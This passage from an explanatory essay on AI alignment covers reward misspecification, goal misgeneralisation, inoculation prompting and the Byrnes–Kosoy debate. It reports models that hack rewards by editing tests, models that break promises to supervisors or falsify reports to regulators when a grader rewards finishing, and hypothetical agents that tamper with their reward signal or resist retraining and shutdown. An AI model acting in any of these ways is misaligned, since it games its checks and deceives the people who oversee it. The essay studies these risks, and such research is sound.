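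Readers of the post objected that the program that filtered the solutions might have missed some hacks. Azarbal did find two or three by hand and removed them, but she had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no such filter. Readers also suspected that the effect came from hidden statistical traces that only a closely related model can pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less, but every model hacked more than it did after standard training, which kept the encouraging instruction. Hidden traces therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody in the discussion had tried training on the final answers alone, which would be the most informative check.

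Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A commenter replied that training on written reasoning clearly makes the model more likely to write such reasoning. But it does not necessarily strengthen the internal computation that originally produced the text, because training changes the parameters in whatever way most easily produces the same words.

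The experiment implies that Kosoy's argument requires the proxy and the intended reward to agree on everything the training reinforces. The 146 solutions would have received the same scores under both rewards, but the model still moved away from the intended goal.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the answers

A model can learn to hack from honest examples when an instruction is dropped, so adding an instruction might stop it from learning to hack from dishonest ones. Two groups tested this idea in 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. During training, they added an instruction that asked for the bad behaviour in the examples, and they left the instruction out when they tested the model.

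Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a harmless case by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematical problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

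Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes greatly reduced general misalignment in all three cases, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction had to describe the behaviour. A similar-looking instruction with no mention of faults in the code did not work.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. To illustrate how this might work, suppose that a malicious assistant would produce a given piece of faulty code with probability 0.9, and a helpful one with probability 0.01. Each such example favours malice by 90 to 1. If the prompt asks for malice, a helpful assistant that follows instructions would also produce the code with probability 0.9. The examples then no longer distinguish between the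 two characters, and the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. GPT-4.1 had already learned to be a helpful assistant, so here the bias favours the intended behaviour.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

| Task | Flaw in the training data | Instruction added in training | Result in testing |
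|---|---|---|---|
| Write short programs | Every solution is rigged to pass the one visible test | Write code that works only on that test | More correct programs and less hacking |
| Score restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambiance always have high scores | Give such reviews higher scores | Recovered most of the lost accuracy with the best instruction |
| Find greatest common divisors | The user's proposed answer is always right | Treat the user's answer as correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss of skill |
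| Reply to posts in a debating forum | The replies are persuasive but abusive | Write a mean reply | Less abuse with four of five instructions, and slightly more persuasive replies |

The review and divisor datasets resemble the cleaning robot's bare rooms, because none of their training labels are wrong. The user was right in every divisor example, so "agree with the user" and "check the user's answer" fitted the data equally well. Without inoculation, the models learned to agree with users who were wrong and to judge reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance. A pretrained model can therefore still learn the cruder of two rules when both fit the data, despite what it already knows about arithmetic and restaurants.

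In the programming task, models trained with two of the four instructions wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a hack. They presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these examples without learning to hack. This is about as close as any experiment comes to a learner acquiring the intended skill from a thoroughly bad signal, but the designers had to know what was wrong with the signal and be able to describe it.

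Wichers and colleagues also looked for a way to choose good instructions in advance. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to suppress more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, the method can be sensitive to wording. In the divisor task, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when the researchers replaced the word "Behave" with "Respond". The selection rule failed for one model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, because no wording could make it hack.

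Inoculation may also hide a bad rule without removing it. Tan and colleagues could bring back the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with instructions about writing code, though these instructions had not appeared in training and did not ask for anything malicious. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that misalignment also returned in inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 under various instructions, including an innocuous one. Such models seem to have learned a rule that applies under a broader condition than the exact words used in training, so a test with the standard prompt would miss it.

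Both 2025 papers trained models on fixed examples, and Tan and colleagues left open whether the method carries over to reinforcement learning. Azarbal and others tried a related method, recontextualisation, in that setting. It generates answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then reinforces them as if they were responses to a more permissive instruction. This reverses the setup in which a model learned to hack from honest solutions. Tan and colleagues report that recontextualisation can reduce how much a model exploits a flawed reward.

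### Whether models follow the grader

A model that hacks its reward may have learned one fixed trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The second possibility is close to Cohen's hypothesis that an agent's goal is the number it receives. Language models are better placed to learn this second behaviour than the agents in simple games were, because they have read about graders, tests and training.

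In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, at different stages of its training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is dealing with. According to OpenAI's version of the post, such reasoning increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games over part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities.

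A model can reason about a grader without obeying it. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical forum post, disputes how Schoen and Nitishinskaya read their transcripts. It also includes their own statements that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very low during the training they examined. The released version of o3 scored lower than the two training versions in *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, which one reader attributed to later safety training. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also seen such reasoning increase when a model received more capability training after its safety training.

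Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tested what models do when the grader and the developers want different things. They could not simply write the conflict into the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose the answer it expects the testers to like. Instead they generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that described what each party preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wanted some feature f and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The measure is

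gap = rate of f (grader wants f, leadership does not) − rate of f (leadership wants f, grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the other party's. The comparison needs both parties because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that everyone else likes it too. This inference spoiled the measurement in early trials with one party at a time.

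Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 from early and late in its capability training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
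|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of its gap comes from the documents that describe a grader who rewards honesty. Those documents made the model far more honest, even though they also said its developers cared more about finishing the task. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

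The researchers also used harmless code-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, to test four versions of o3 on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

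Models that had learned to hack rewards sided with the grader even more strongly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one style preference, the average gap was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

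To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents may also change a model in unintended ways.

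Some evidence also comes from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

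These results don't show that a model values the score for its own sake. It could follow the grader as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both cases. The results also don't show that inductive bias alone is responsible. If the grader made mistakes during o3's training, the rewards themselves would have favoured following it over following the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues argue that a bias might contribute because working out what the grader rewards is one strategy that scores well in almost every training environment, whereas doing what the developers intend may require a different strategy in each.

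Training in a wider range of situations may not remove a language model's habit of predicting what its grader will approve, although it did remove the agents' habit of running past the coin. A model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward in every new situation the designers add. Its behaviour without a grader would be unpredictable, because the approval it was tracking would no longer exist.

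## Whether misgeneralisation can cancel misspecification

Some of the language models in these experiments improved on the flawed labels they learned from, and others carried a narrow flaw into unrelated conversations. Cancellation would require more than improving on flawed labels. A capable agent trained on a bad reward would have to end up with a good goal because it misgeneralised in the right way. Byrnes thought this was possible in principle and wanted people to listen to any specific argument for it. Kosoy thought the one argument Byrnes offered did not describe a cancellation.

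### What would count as a cancellation

Let J(π, r) be the total reward that a policy π earns under a reward function r, and let π_p be the policy that earns the most under the proxy. The designers have misspecified the reward if π_p does badly by the intended reward. Training may produce some other policy, π, and its shortfall is an improvement if

J(π, r_p) < J(π_p, r_p) and J(π, r_t) > J(π_p, r_t)

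An incompetent agent can satisfy both conditions. If the cleaning robot would break a vase on its way to the lens, the owner is better off with a robot that gets stuck under the first chair. Kosoy therefore added that the system has to remain highly capable. In a full cancellation, J(π, r_t) is close to the best any policy could achieve, and the agent behaves well in every distinguishing situation it meets.

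Avoiding one particular failure is a much weaker result. The table shows the scores of four robots for one hour in the living room, with hidden dirt counted as dirt. All four could have behaved the same way in the bare rooms.

| What the robot does | Proxy reward | Intended reward | Leaves the lens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs the cloth | 3,590 | 0 | No |
| Pushes the dirt under the rug in two minutes | 3,480 | 0 | Yes |
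| Sweeps for ten minutes | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Cleans along the walls and ignores a spill in the middle | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Three of the robots leave the lens alone, but only one cleans the floor. The amount of proxy reward a robot gives up doesn't identify the good one. The robot that cleans gives up 590 points, while the robots that give up 110 and 3,590 both leave the floor dirty.

### Turner's account of what reward does

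Turner gave the best-known reason to expect trained agents to fall short of maximum reward when he argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of an agent trained with policy-gradient methods. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing its task to doing the task without reward. He doubted that training would produce agents whose main aim was reward.

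Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Few of these thoughts are about reward. He applies the same reasoning to an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin. Its trainer presses a button after each success, which strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. The agent may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no earlier press has strengthened a computation aimed at doing so.

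Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that want reward. In Turner's example, an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Kosoy's second premise has the same ambiguity. Kosoy resolves it by appealing to simplicity, which favours a rule about the signal, whereas Turner appeals to what the agent was already computing when the reward arrived. In a robot that has only just learned to sweep, those computations concern dirt and brooms.

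Another reply is that some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward. The proofs assume, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that an agent in the real world would soon destroy itself by doing this. Critics answered that his argument covers only one family of algorithms and poorly describes systems such as AlphaZero, which plan by searching through possible moves.

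Turner has since conceded that he overlooked pretraining. He had assumed that an agent would start with no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise unless someone trains for it. He cites an Anthropic experiment that led a model by stages towards editing its own reward function. The model made that edit in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He would count himself wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chose reward over its task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The finding by Højmark and colleagues that models increasingly side with the grader is some evidence against him, but it does not meet that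 standard.

Even if Turner's thesis were right, most misspecification would remain. Turner distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, which can happen even if the agent doesn't care about reward. If a robot accidentally knocks a cloth over the lens in training and is rewarded, it becomes more likely to do it again, whether or not it has any notion of reward. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a learner will adopt the rule that reward is whatever number arrives, but not a reason to doubt that it will adopt the rule that the picture should be free of dirt.

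### An agent that never takes the winning action

Byrnes argued for cancellation on this narrower ground. He imagined a sequence of actions, A, that earns the highest possible reward in a way people would hate, such as the agent hacking into its own memory. A is so intricate that the agent would practically never find it by chance. If A took 20 particular steps with ten options at each, random attempts would succeed once in 10^20, or about once in three million years at a million attempts a second.

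Many agents learn by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate V(s) of the future reward to expect from each situation s. In its simplest form, each step changes the estimate by

change in V(s) = α · [r + γV(s') − V(s)]

where r is the reward just received, s' is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The formula applies only to situations the agent has entered. An agent that has never carried out A has never received its reward, so nothing has raised its estimate of the situations along the way.

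The agent may eventually become clever enough to work out that A exists. By then it has other goals, and it can foresee that the reward from A would change them, so it avoids A, as many people avoid addictive drugs. The reward function is still misspecified, since A gets the highest reward, but the agent's owners are better off because it never learns to want A.

Kosoy first asked why the agent wouldn't find A, since reinforcement learning is not a random search. Byrnes's story depends on timing, because there may be a period in which the agent can already find A by reasoning but does not yet foresee, or care, what A would do to its goals. Turner had faced a similar question about an agent that presses the reward button while exploring, and he advised keeping the button away from the agent until it can model the effects of pressing it. The safe outcome then depends on a precaution by the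 designers as well as on the learner.

Byrnes also gives a human example: he has never taken cocaine and would go out of his way to avoid it, although it is pleasurable. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he adds that some people go further and take medicines such as naltrexone, in effect editing their reward function to match what they already value. He notes that the example sounds reassuring because we see it from the agent's point of view. For a programmer who wrote the reward function, an agent that edits it is hard to predict.

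Kosoy did not think the drug analogy was strong evidence. The analogy would illustrate her opponents' point if the brain were a simple reinforcement learner trained on pleasure and pain, but she thinks the brain is closer to what she calls a metacognitive agent. Roughly, such an agent learns a policy that does nearly as well as possible given a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Its prior can therefore lead it to regard a drug as a trap and refuse it without ever having tried it. Byrnes asked whether future AI might be built the same way, in which case the analogy would hold after all. Kosoy agreed that frameworks with an explicit prior are useful for avoiding such traps, but they are a proposal for designing agents differently and give no reason to expect ordinary training to avoid the traps by luck.

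### Whether escaping one failure is progress

Byrnes saw the avoidance of wireheading as one possible part of an alignment plan. He told Kosoy that he was much more open to a story in which two errors cancel and prevent wireheading than to one in which cancellation solves the whole alignment problem.

Byrnes replied that he was not thinking of a complete plan. He was much more open to the idea that two errors could cancel and prevent one failure, wireheading, than to the idea that cancellation could solve the whole alignment problem. He thought avoiding wireheading could be one part of a plan whose other parts do the selecting. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that noticing faulty navigation is not part of a plan to reach Mars. Byrnes ended by saying that he had no plan for alignment at present, and that they could talk again if he ever had one that used a partial cancellation.

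Which of them is right depends on the rules that remain once the agent has avoided wireheading. The table illustrates this using the invented description lengths from the discussion of human preferences, with the rule about the signal removed and the other probabilities rescaled. It covers a robot that knows nothing about people and a robot with a detailed model of them.

| Rule for the reward | No model of people | Same, without the signal rule | Model of people | Same, without the signal rule |
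|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 9% | 32% |
| No dirt in the picture | 1.5% | Almost 100% | 1% | 4% |
| What the owner will approve | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 18% | 64% |
| Whatever number arrives | 98.5% | Removed | 72% | Removed |

The robot without a model of people goes from one bad rule to another, as Kosoy said. For the robot with such a model, the intended rule becomes more than three times as likely. But the most likely rule is then the owner's approval, so the plan still needs something else to deal with that.

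If the agent avoids A by guarding its goals, this can preserve a cancellation that has already happened but cannot bring one about, because the agent guards bad goals as well as good ones. If the robot already wants a clean picture, for example, the same foresight that keeps it from tampering with the signal would lead it to resist the owner's attempts to retrain it.

### Too much updating and too little

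Byrnes developed the idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He studies a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, that would learn roughly as he thinks the brain does. It would continuously run two learning algorithms, one that learns facts about the world and another that uses reward to adjust what the system wants. For example, a person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, while a person who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire to do it again.

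Byrnes calls the adjustment of desires "sculpting". The longer it continues, the more closely the system's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, a system with thoroughly sculpted desires might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. Byrnes therefore asks whether designers could stop the sculpting, at least in some situations, while the system keeps learning facts. On this account, specification gaming results when desires update towards a flawed reward, and goal misgeneralisation results when they fail to update, so the two could cancel only if desires updated part of the way.

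Byrnes describes several ways to stop. Designers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the network, turn it into a very strong desire by hand, and prevent any other desire from rivalling it. Wentworth proposed a similar scheme in 2022. Alternatively, the system could limit its own updates by editing its learning rates or by what Byrnes calls deliberate incomplete exploration, just as he avoids cigarettes so that he won't get addicted. He expects most systems with long-term goals to resist changes to those goals, but he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they age.

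A third approach makes the reward depend on the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes illustrates it with a supernatural being who offers him secret bargains that harm distant aliens. On the first day, a speck of dust in one alien's eye would save 100,000 people from HIV, and he accepts. By the tenth day, the being offers a small bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for sacrificing a planet of billions, and he refuses, although nobody would find out. An AI rewarded only for visible behaviour would learn from each undetected offence that it gains from such offences. Byrnes does not learn this, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to him.

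Byrnes suggests that the brain adjusts its sense of compassion only when other people are physically present. When they are absent, the learned reaction still operates but the learning rate is zero, so people don't unlearn compassion by cheating friends who are out of sight. Here a selective failure to learn would produce better behaviour, but the selectivity comes from the design of the reward rather than from chance. This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes calls it simplified. One reader objected that for most of history people were indifferent to suffering in front of them, such as that of slaves, and argued that much of present-day morality comes from culture and reasoning.

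Stopping the updates also creates problems, of which Byrnes considers path-dependence the lesser. If a system locks in its current desires, the outcome depends on which desires it acquired early, which in turn depends on its inductive bias, its training environment and perhaps the random seed. People can at least predict what a reward-maximising system will do to the extent that they can read the reward function and work out what would score well.

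The greater problem is how the system extends its concepts to new situations. Suppose it wants human flourishing and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Some of what people associate with flourishing counts in favour of doing so, and some counts against. A person would decide by repeatedly consulting their own moral reactions. The system has the associations but not those reactions. Byrnes warns that the concept of flourishing seems easy to extend only because, when we ask whether something counts as flourishing, we are largely asking whether it is good.

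A reader of the post replied that language models already reason sensibly about strange cases, using moral intuitions from their training text and later training. Byrnes had already argued that such cases are not truly new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects a system's mistakes in extending concepts to be blatant, but admits he has no crisp argument for this, and other researchers expect milder failures. The disagreement matters to the hope that misgeneralisation can cancel misspecification because, if the failures are mild, stopping the updates might leave an imperfect but tolerable system.

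### Why stopping early does not select the intended goal

Statisticians have long used early stopping for a reason that sounds similar. A model that fits its data too closely learns noise as well as the real pattern. The real pattern is usually simpler, so the model learns it first, and stopping then gives better predictions. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, also discourage fitting noise. If a reward function were a simple intention with complicated errors added, these three forms of regularisation might keep the intention and remove the errors.

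In Wentworth's *Alignment by Default*, the simple hypothesis is a model of human values, and the more complicated one, which fits the data better, is a model of how the designers collected the data. Byrnes doubts that what people want is generally simpler than nearby things they don't want. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading", both of which require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught" first, because people show annoyance when they catch a deception. If so, the system learns the wrong goal from its first update, and stopping training earlier would not give it the right one.

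Stopping training early helps if the learner reaches the intended rule before the flaw. In Byrnes's example, it reaches the flaw first. Some of the student models trained by Burns and colleagues did perform best partway through training, but they had already learned much of the relevant skill during pretraining, whereas their supervisors' mistakes were new to them.

He also sets aside the penalties that keep a language model close to its earlier behaviour, including Laidlaw and colleagues' improved versions, because they restrict what a system does and he wants to restrict how its desires change. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been, so the desire has not yet affected his travels, though it might. Penalties on unfamiliar behaviour would also rule out the inventive plans he thinks an AGI will need in order to defend people against other AIs. Each of his own examples blocks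 some updates to desires and allows others, which a uniform penalty or a fixed stopping time cannot do.

### The proposal for an era of experience

Byrnes applied the same reasoning to a 2025 proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine these quantities to suit the user. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the formula would change over time based on the user's satisfaction.

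Byrnes lists ways to exploit such a reward. An agent could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. Letting feedback choose among many reward formulas does not help if every formula leads to such exploits, and an agent could also obtain good feedback by force. Byrnes grants that goal misgeneralisation could in theory offset the flawed reward by distorting the agent's motives equally in the opposite direction. But he considers this unlikely a priori, notes that Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect it, and predicts that it will not happen for their proposal or anything like it.

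Byrnes gave a reason in the discussion that followed. These agents would keep learning while in use. If an agent overrates a new plan because its goal has misgeneralised, it carries out the plan, receives a disappointing reward and corrects the estimate. Misgeneralisation therefore tends to disappear, and the agent's desires move closer to the flawed reward. A capable learner would also explore widely enough to find strategies nobody would have predicted. Byrnes pointed out that people now eat ice cream, play video games and use social media, which all strongly trigger the brain's innate rewards but would have seemed very unlikely strategies 100,000 years ago.

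He makes two exceptions. An agent cannot correct a mistake after an irreversible action, such as copying itself elsewhere or rewriting its reward function, and it will not correct a mistake about a situation it deliberately avoids. If the robot overrates a plan, it tries the plan and corrects the error, but if it underrates a plan, it never tries it and the error remains. The misgeneralisations that survive long training are therefore mostly aversions. An aversion to the cloth would help the owner, which is the kind of case Byrnes described with A, but the robot could just as easily keep an aversion to rooms with visitors in them.

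Another participant objected that the reward cannot correct an agent on questions it has no bearing on. For example, human rewards do not settle whether to value only biological humans or any mind that can suffer, including one running on a computer. An agent could match the reward on everything it had done and still have one of many different goals for a transformed future. Byrnes replied that his post dealt with the cruder danger of an AI that schemes to seize power, and he accepted that generalisation matters a great deal once an agent can modify itself. An inductive bias could still favour the intended goal on such questions, but nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think it would.

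### What the number of bad goals can show

Without a specific argument, people tend to judge how likely cancellation is by counting the bad outcomes. A learner can miss the highest proxy reward in many ways, and few of them lead to the intended goal, so cancellation looks improbable. This reasoning has the same form as the counting argument for scheming. Turner, using material from Belrose and Pope, rejected that argument because it would also rule out generalisation.

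The full version of Belrose and Pope's essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), adds an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks were almost perfect in training but got less than 53% right in testing, where guessing would get 50%. Their parameter settings were close to those of a network found by ordinary training, which got 98.5% right. Ordinary training therefore avoided the bad solutions even though there were many nearby.

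Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities if nothing favours one over another. The answer it gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A die could come to rest at any angle, yet it almost never stands on a corner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if the midpoint is chosen at random within the circle.

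Kosoy answered that her opponents had confused aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, as in a fair coin toss, with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing what the process is. The counting argument can be read as describing what someone who does not know how deep learning works should expect, without implying that training picks goals at random. If we fully understood deep learning, we might find that a certain method almost always produces the same bizarre goal. That would be consistent with having spread our probability over many goals beforehand.

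Suppose researchers can imagine 100 learning algorithms, each of which always gives the same result. Ninety memorise their training data and fail on everything else. Of the ten that generalise, eight lead to the proxy and two to the intended goal. Someone who knows only that deep learning is one of the 100 should give it a 2% probability of leading to the intended goal. Finding out that deep learning generalises rules out the 90 and raises that probability to 20%. This is good news, but the proxy is still four times as likely as the intended goal, because the algorithms that lead to the proxy also generalise.

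Kosoy made much the same argument about the real case. Decades of research selected deep learning for its ability to generalise, so its success on ordinary tasks should not be surprising. That success implies some preference for simple explanations, but as far as anyone can tell, such a preference does not strongly favour alignment. She also noted that when a network generalises badly, researchers add data until it does better, which they could not do if the failure had killed everyone.

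Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope were criticising, gave a similar reply. Bob went out to eat on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Suppose he also had a free afternoon in a town with 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he played golf. This refutes a guess about his afternoon based on the number of venues, but it reveals little about his taste in food unless he chose golf because of a preference that also applies to restaurants. Similarly, Belrose and Pope would need to identify a feature of networks that explains why they generalise and also makes them unlikely to scheme.

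They do propose such features. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, and a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply once it sees a chance to escape. The same bias might protect the cleaning robot's owner, since sweeping in every room is more uniform than sweeping in some and hanging cloths in others. This is the kind of specific cancellation argument Byrnes asked for, and it works for a robot that has learned a habit. But a robot that plans can have the same goal in every room and still act very differently when a cloth is within reach, so the argument needs evidence about how the network chooses its actions.

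Another example in their essay gives Kosoy some support, though they did not intend it to. A hospital system proposes many plans for operations and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Belrose and Pope argue that a system with more plans to choose from would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital. So a system can fail to pursue its score in the cunning way that people fear and still be useless to the patients.

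### Counting programs instead of goals

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that counting and simplicity arguments can be the same argument. Consider all programs that are n bits long, and give each the same probability. If a goal takes L bits to specify at the start of a program, the other n − L bits can be anything, so the share of programs with that goal is

2^(n − L) / 2^n = 2^(−L)

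This is the simplicity prior from the earlier calculations. Counting every program equally therefore gives some goals and functions much more weight than others. Simple functions correspond to many programs, so this kind of count predicts that a learner will generalise. The success of deep learning refutes a count in which every function is equally likely, but not this one.

For neural networks, the equivalent is to count the parameter settings that produce each function, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that simple functions have more of these settings in small networks. Turner accepts that this would be the right thing to count, but he doubts that anyone understands large networks well enough to count the settings that produce scheming. He also considers the Solomonoff prior irrelevant to large networks. Kosoy agrees that the Solomonoff prior is a flawed model of deep learning, but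 concludes that this leaves us not knowing whether we are safe, rather than giving us reason to think we are.

Belrose and Pope also reject arguments from simplicity. Like Carlsmith, they warn that calling a goal simple may only repeat that it is likely. Their own reason is that the language used to describe hypotheses may give the likely ones short descriptions. In their parody of such arguments, a network that memorises its training data should win because it could follow a very simple rule on all other data, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a different rule does not seem simple. The parody fails against Kosoy's argument for a similar reason, because "no dirt in the picture" is a single rule that covers both the bare rooms and the living room. Their objection about the choice of language does apply to her argument,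 as it did when a model of people shortened the description of what the owner wants.

In the same discussion, a critic of counting arguments cited the coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The critic pointed out that moving the coin in a few per cent of levels made agents go for it much more often, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. A defender replied that weighting the possible goals by any plausible prior for networks still leaves those that suit people heavily outnumbered. The experiment supports the critic when the intended goal is about as simple as touching a coin and the training levels distinguish it from the alternatives. It does not help with Kosoy's case, in which the goal is complicated and no training situation distinguishes it.

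In the comments on the 2026 post, its author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how systems are really trained. He supposed that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet many such animals have legs because evolution favours them. Counting is therefore a reason not to assume that misgeneralisation will cancel misspecification, but a selection process can make a rare property common, and someone who understood the process well enough could overrule the counting argument.

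### What a specific argument would have to show

Byrnes listed the questions that such an argument would need to answer: which reinforcement learning algorithm the designers use, how it explores, what its inductive bias is, and what environment it learns in. Kosoy's objection means that, for the cleaning robot, the argument must also explain why the learner would prefer the owner's wishes to every serious rival, including the clean picture, the patched proxy and the owner's approval. Showing that the bias disfavours seizing the signal is not enough.

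Anyone who argues that misgeneralisation can cancel misspecification must explain when the learner acquires the intended goal and why it keeps that goal. Byrnes's mechanism accounts for the second, because an agent that understands its own training can avoid experiences that would change its goals. To complete the argument, he would need evidence that the agent has the intended goal before it gains that understanding, and that it does not discover how to exploit the flawed reward in the meantime. A system that learns after release would need protection against a flawed reward for as long as it runs. If the protection works by stopping updates, someone must also explain how the system will extend its goal to situations that did not exist when the updates stopped.

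Finally, proponents of the argument should use it to predict a result that its critics would not. For the robot, they might predict that a good planner trained only in bare rooms will sweep in the living room even when it knows exactly how much reward it would get by covering the lens with the cloth. A harder test would be to let the cloth fall over the lens by accident, give the robot its reward of 1 per second for an afternoon while training continues, and see whether it pulls the cloth down and picks up the broom.

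## Ways to avoid relying on the learner's bias

Nobody has shown that a learner's bias would favour the intended reward over every proxy that matches it in training, so designers may prefer a method that does not depend on that bias. Penalties for departing from a reference policy help only near familiar behaviour, and inoculation prompting helps only with flaws that someone can describe. Other proposals add training situations in which the candidate rewards differ, keep the system uncertain about which of several rewards is intended, or replace the unknown bias with a prior that the designers choose.

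### Searching for situations that separate two goals

In the coin experiments, agents stopped running past the coin once it appeared in random places in a few per cent of training levels. The researchers could arrange this because they knew the rival goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that searches for such levels without knowing the rival goal. In that paper's setting, the agent always receives the intended reward, and the proxy is only another goal that it might learn.

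A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended reward. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible intended reward. In a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and so is a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

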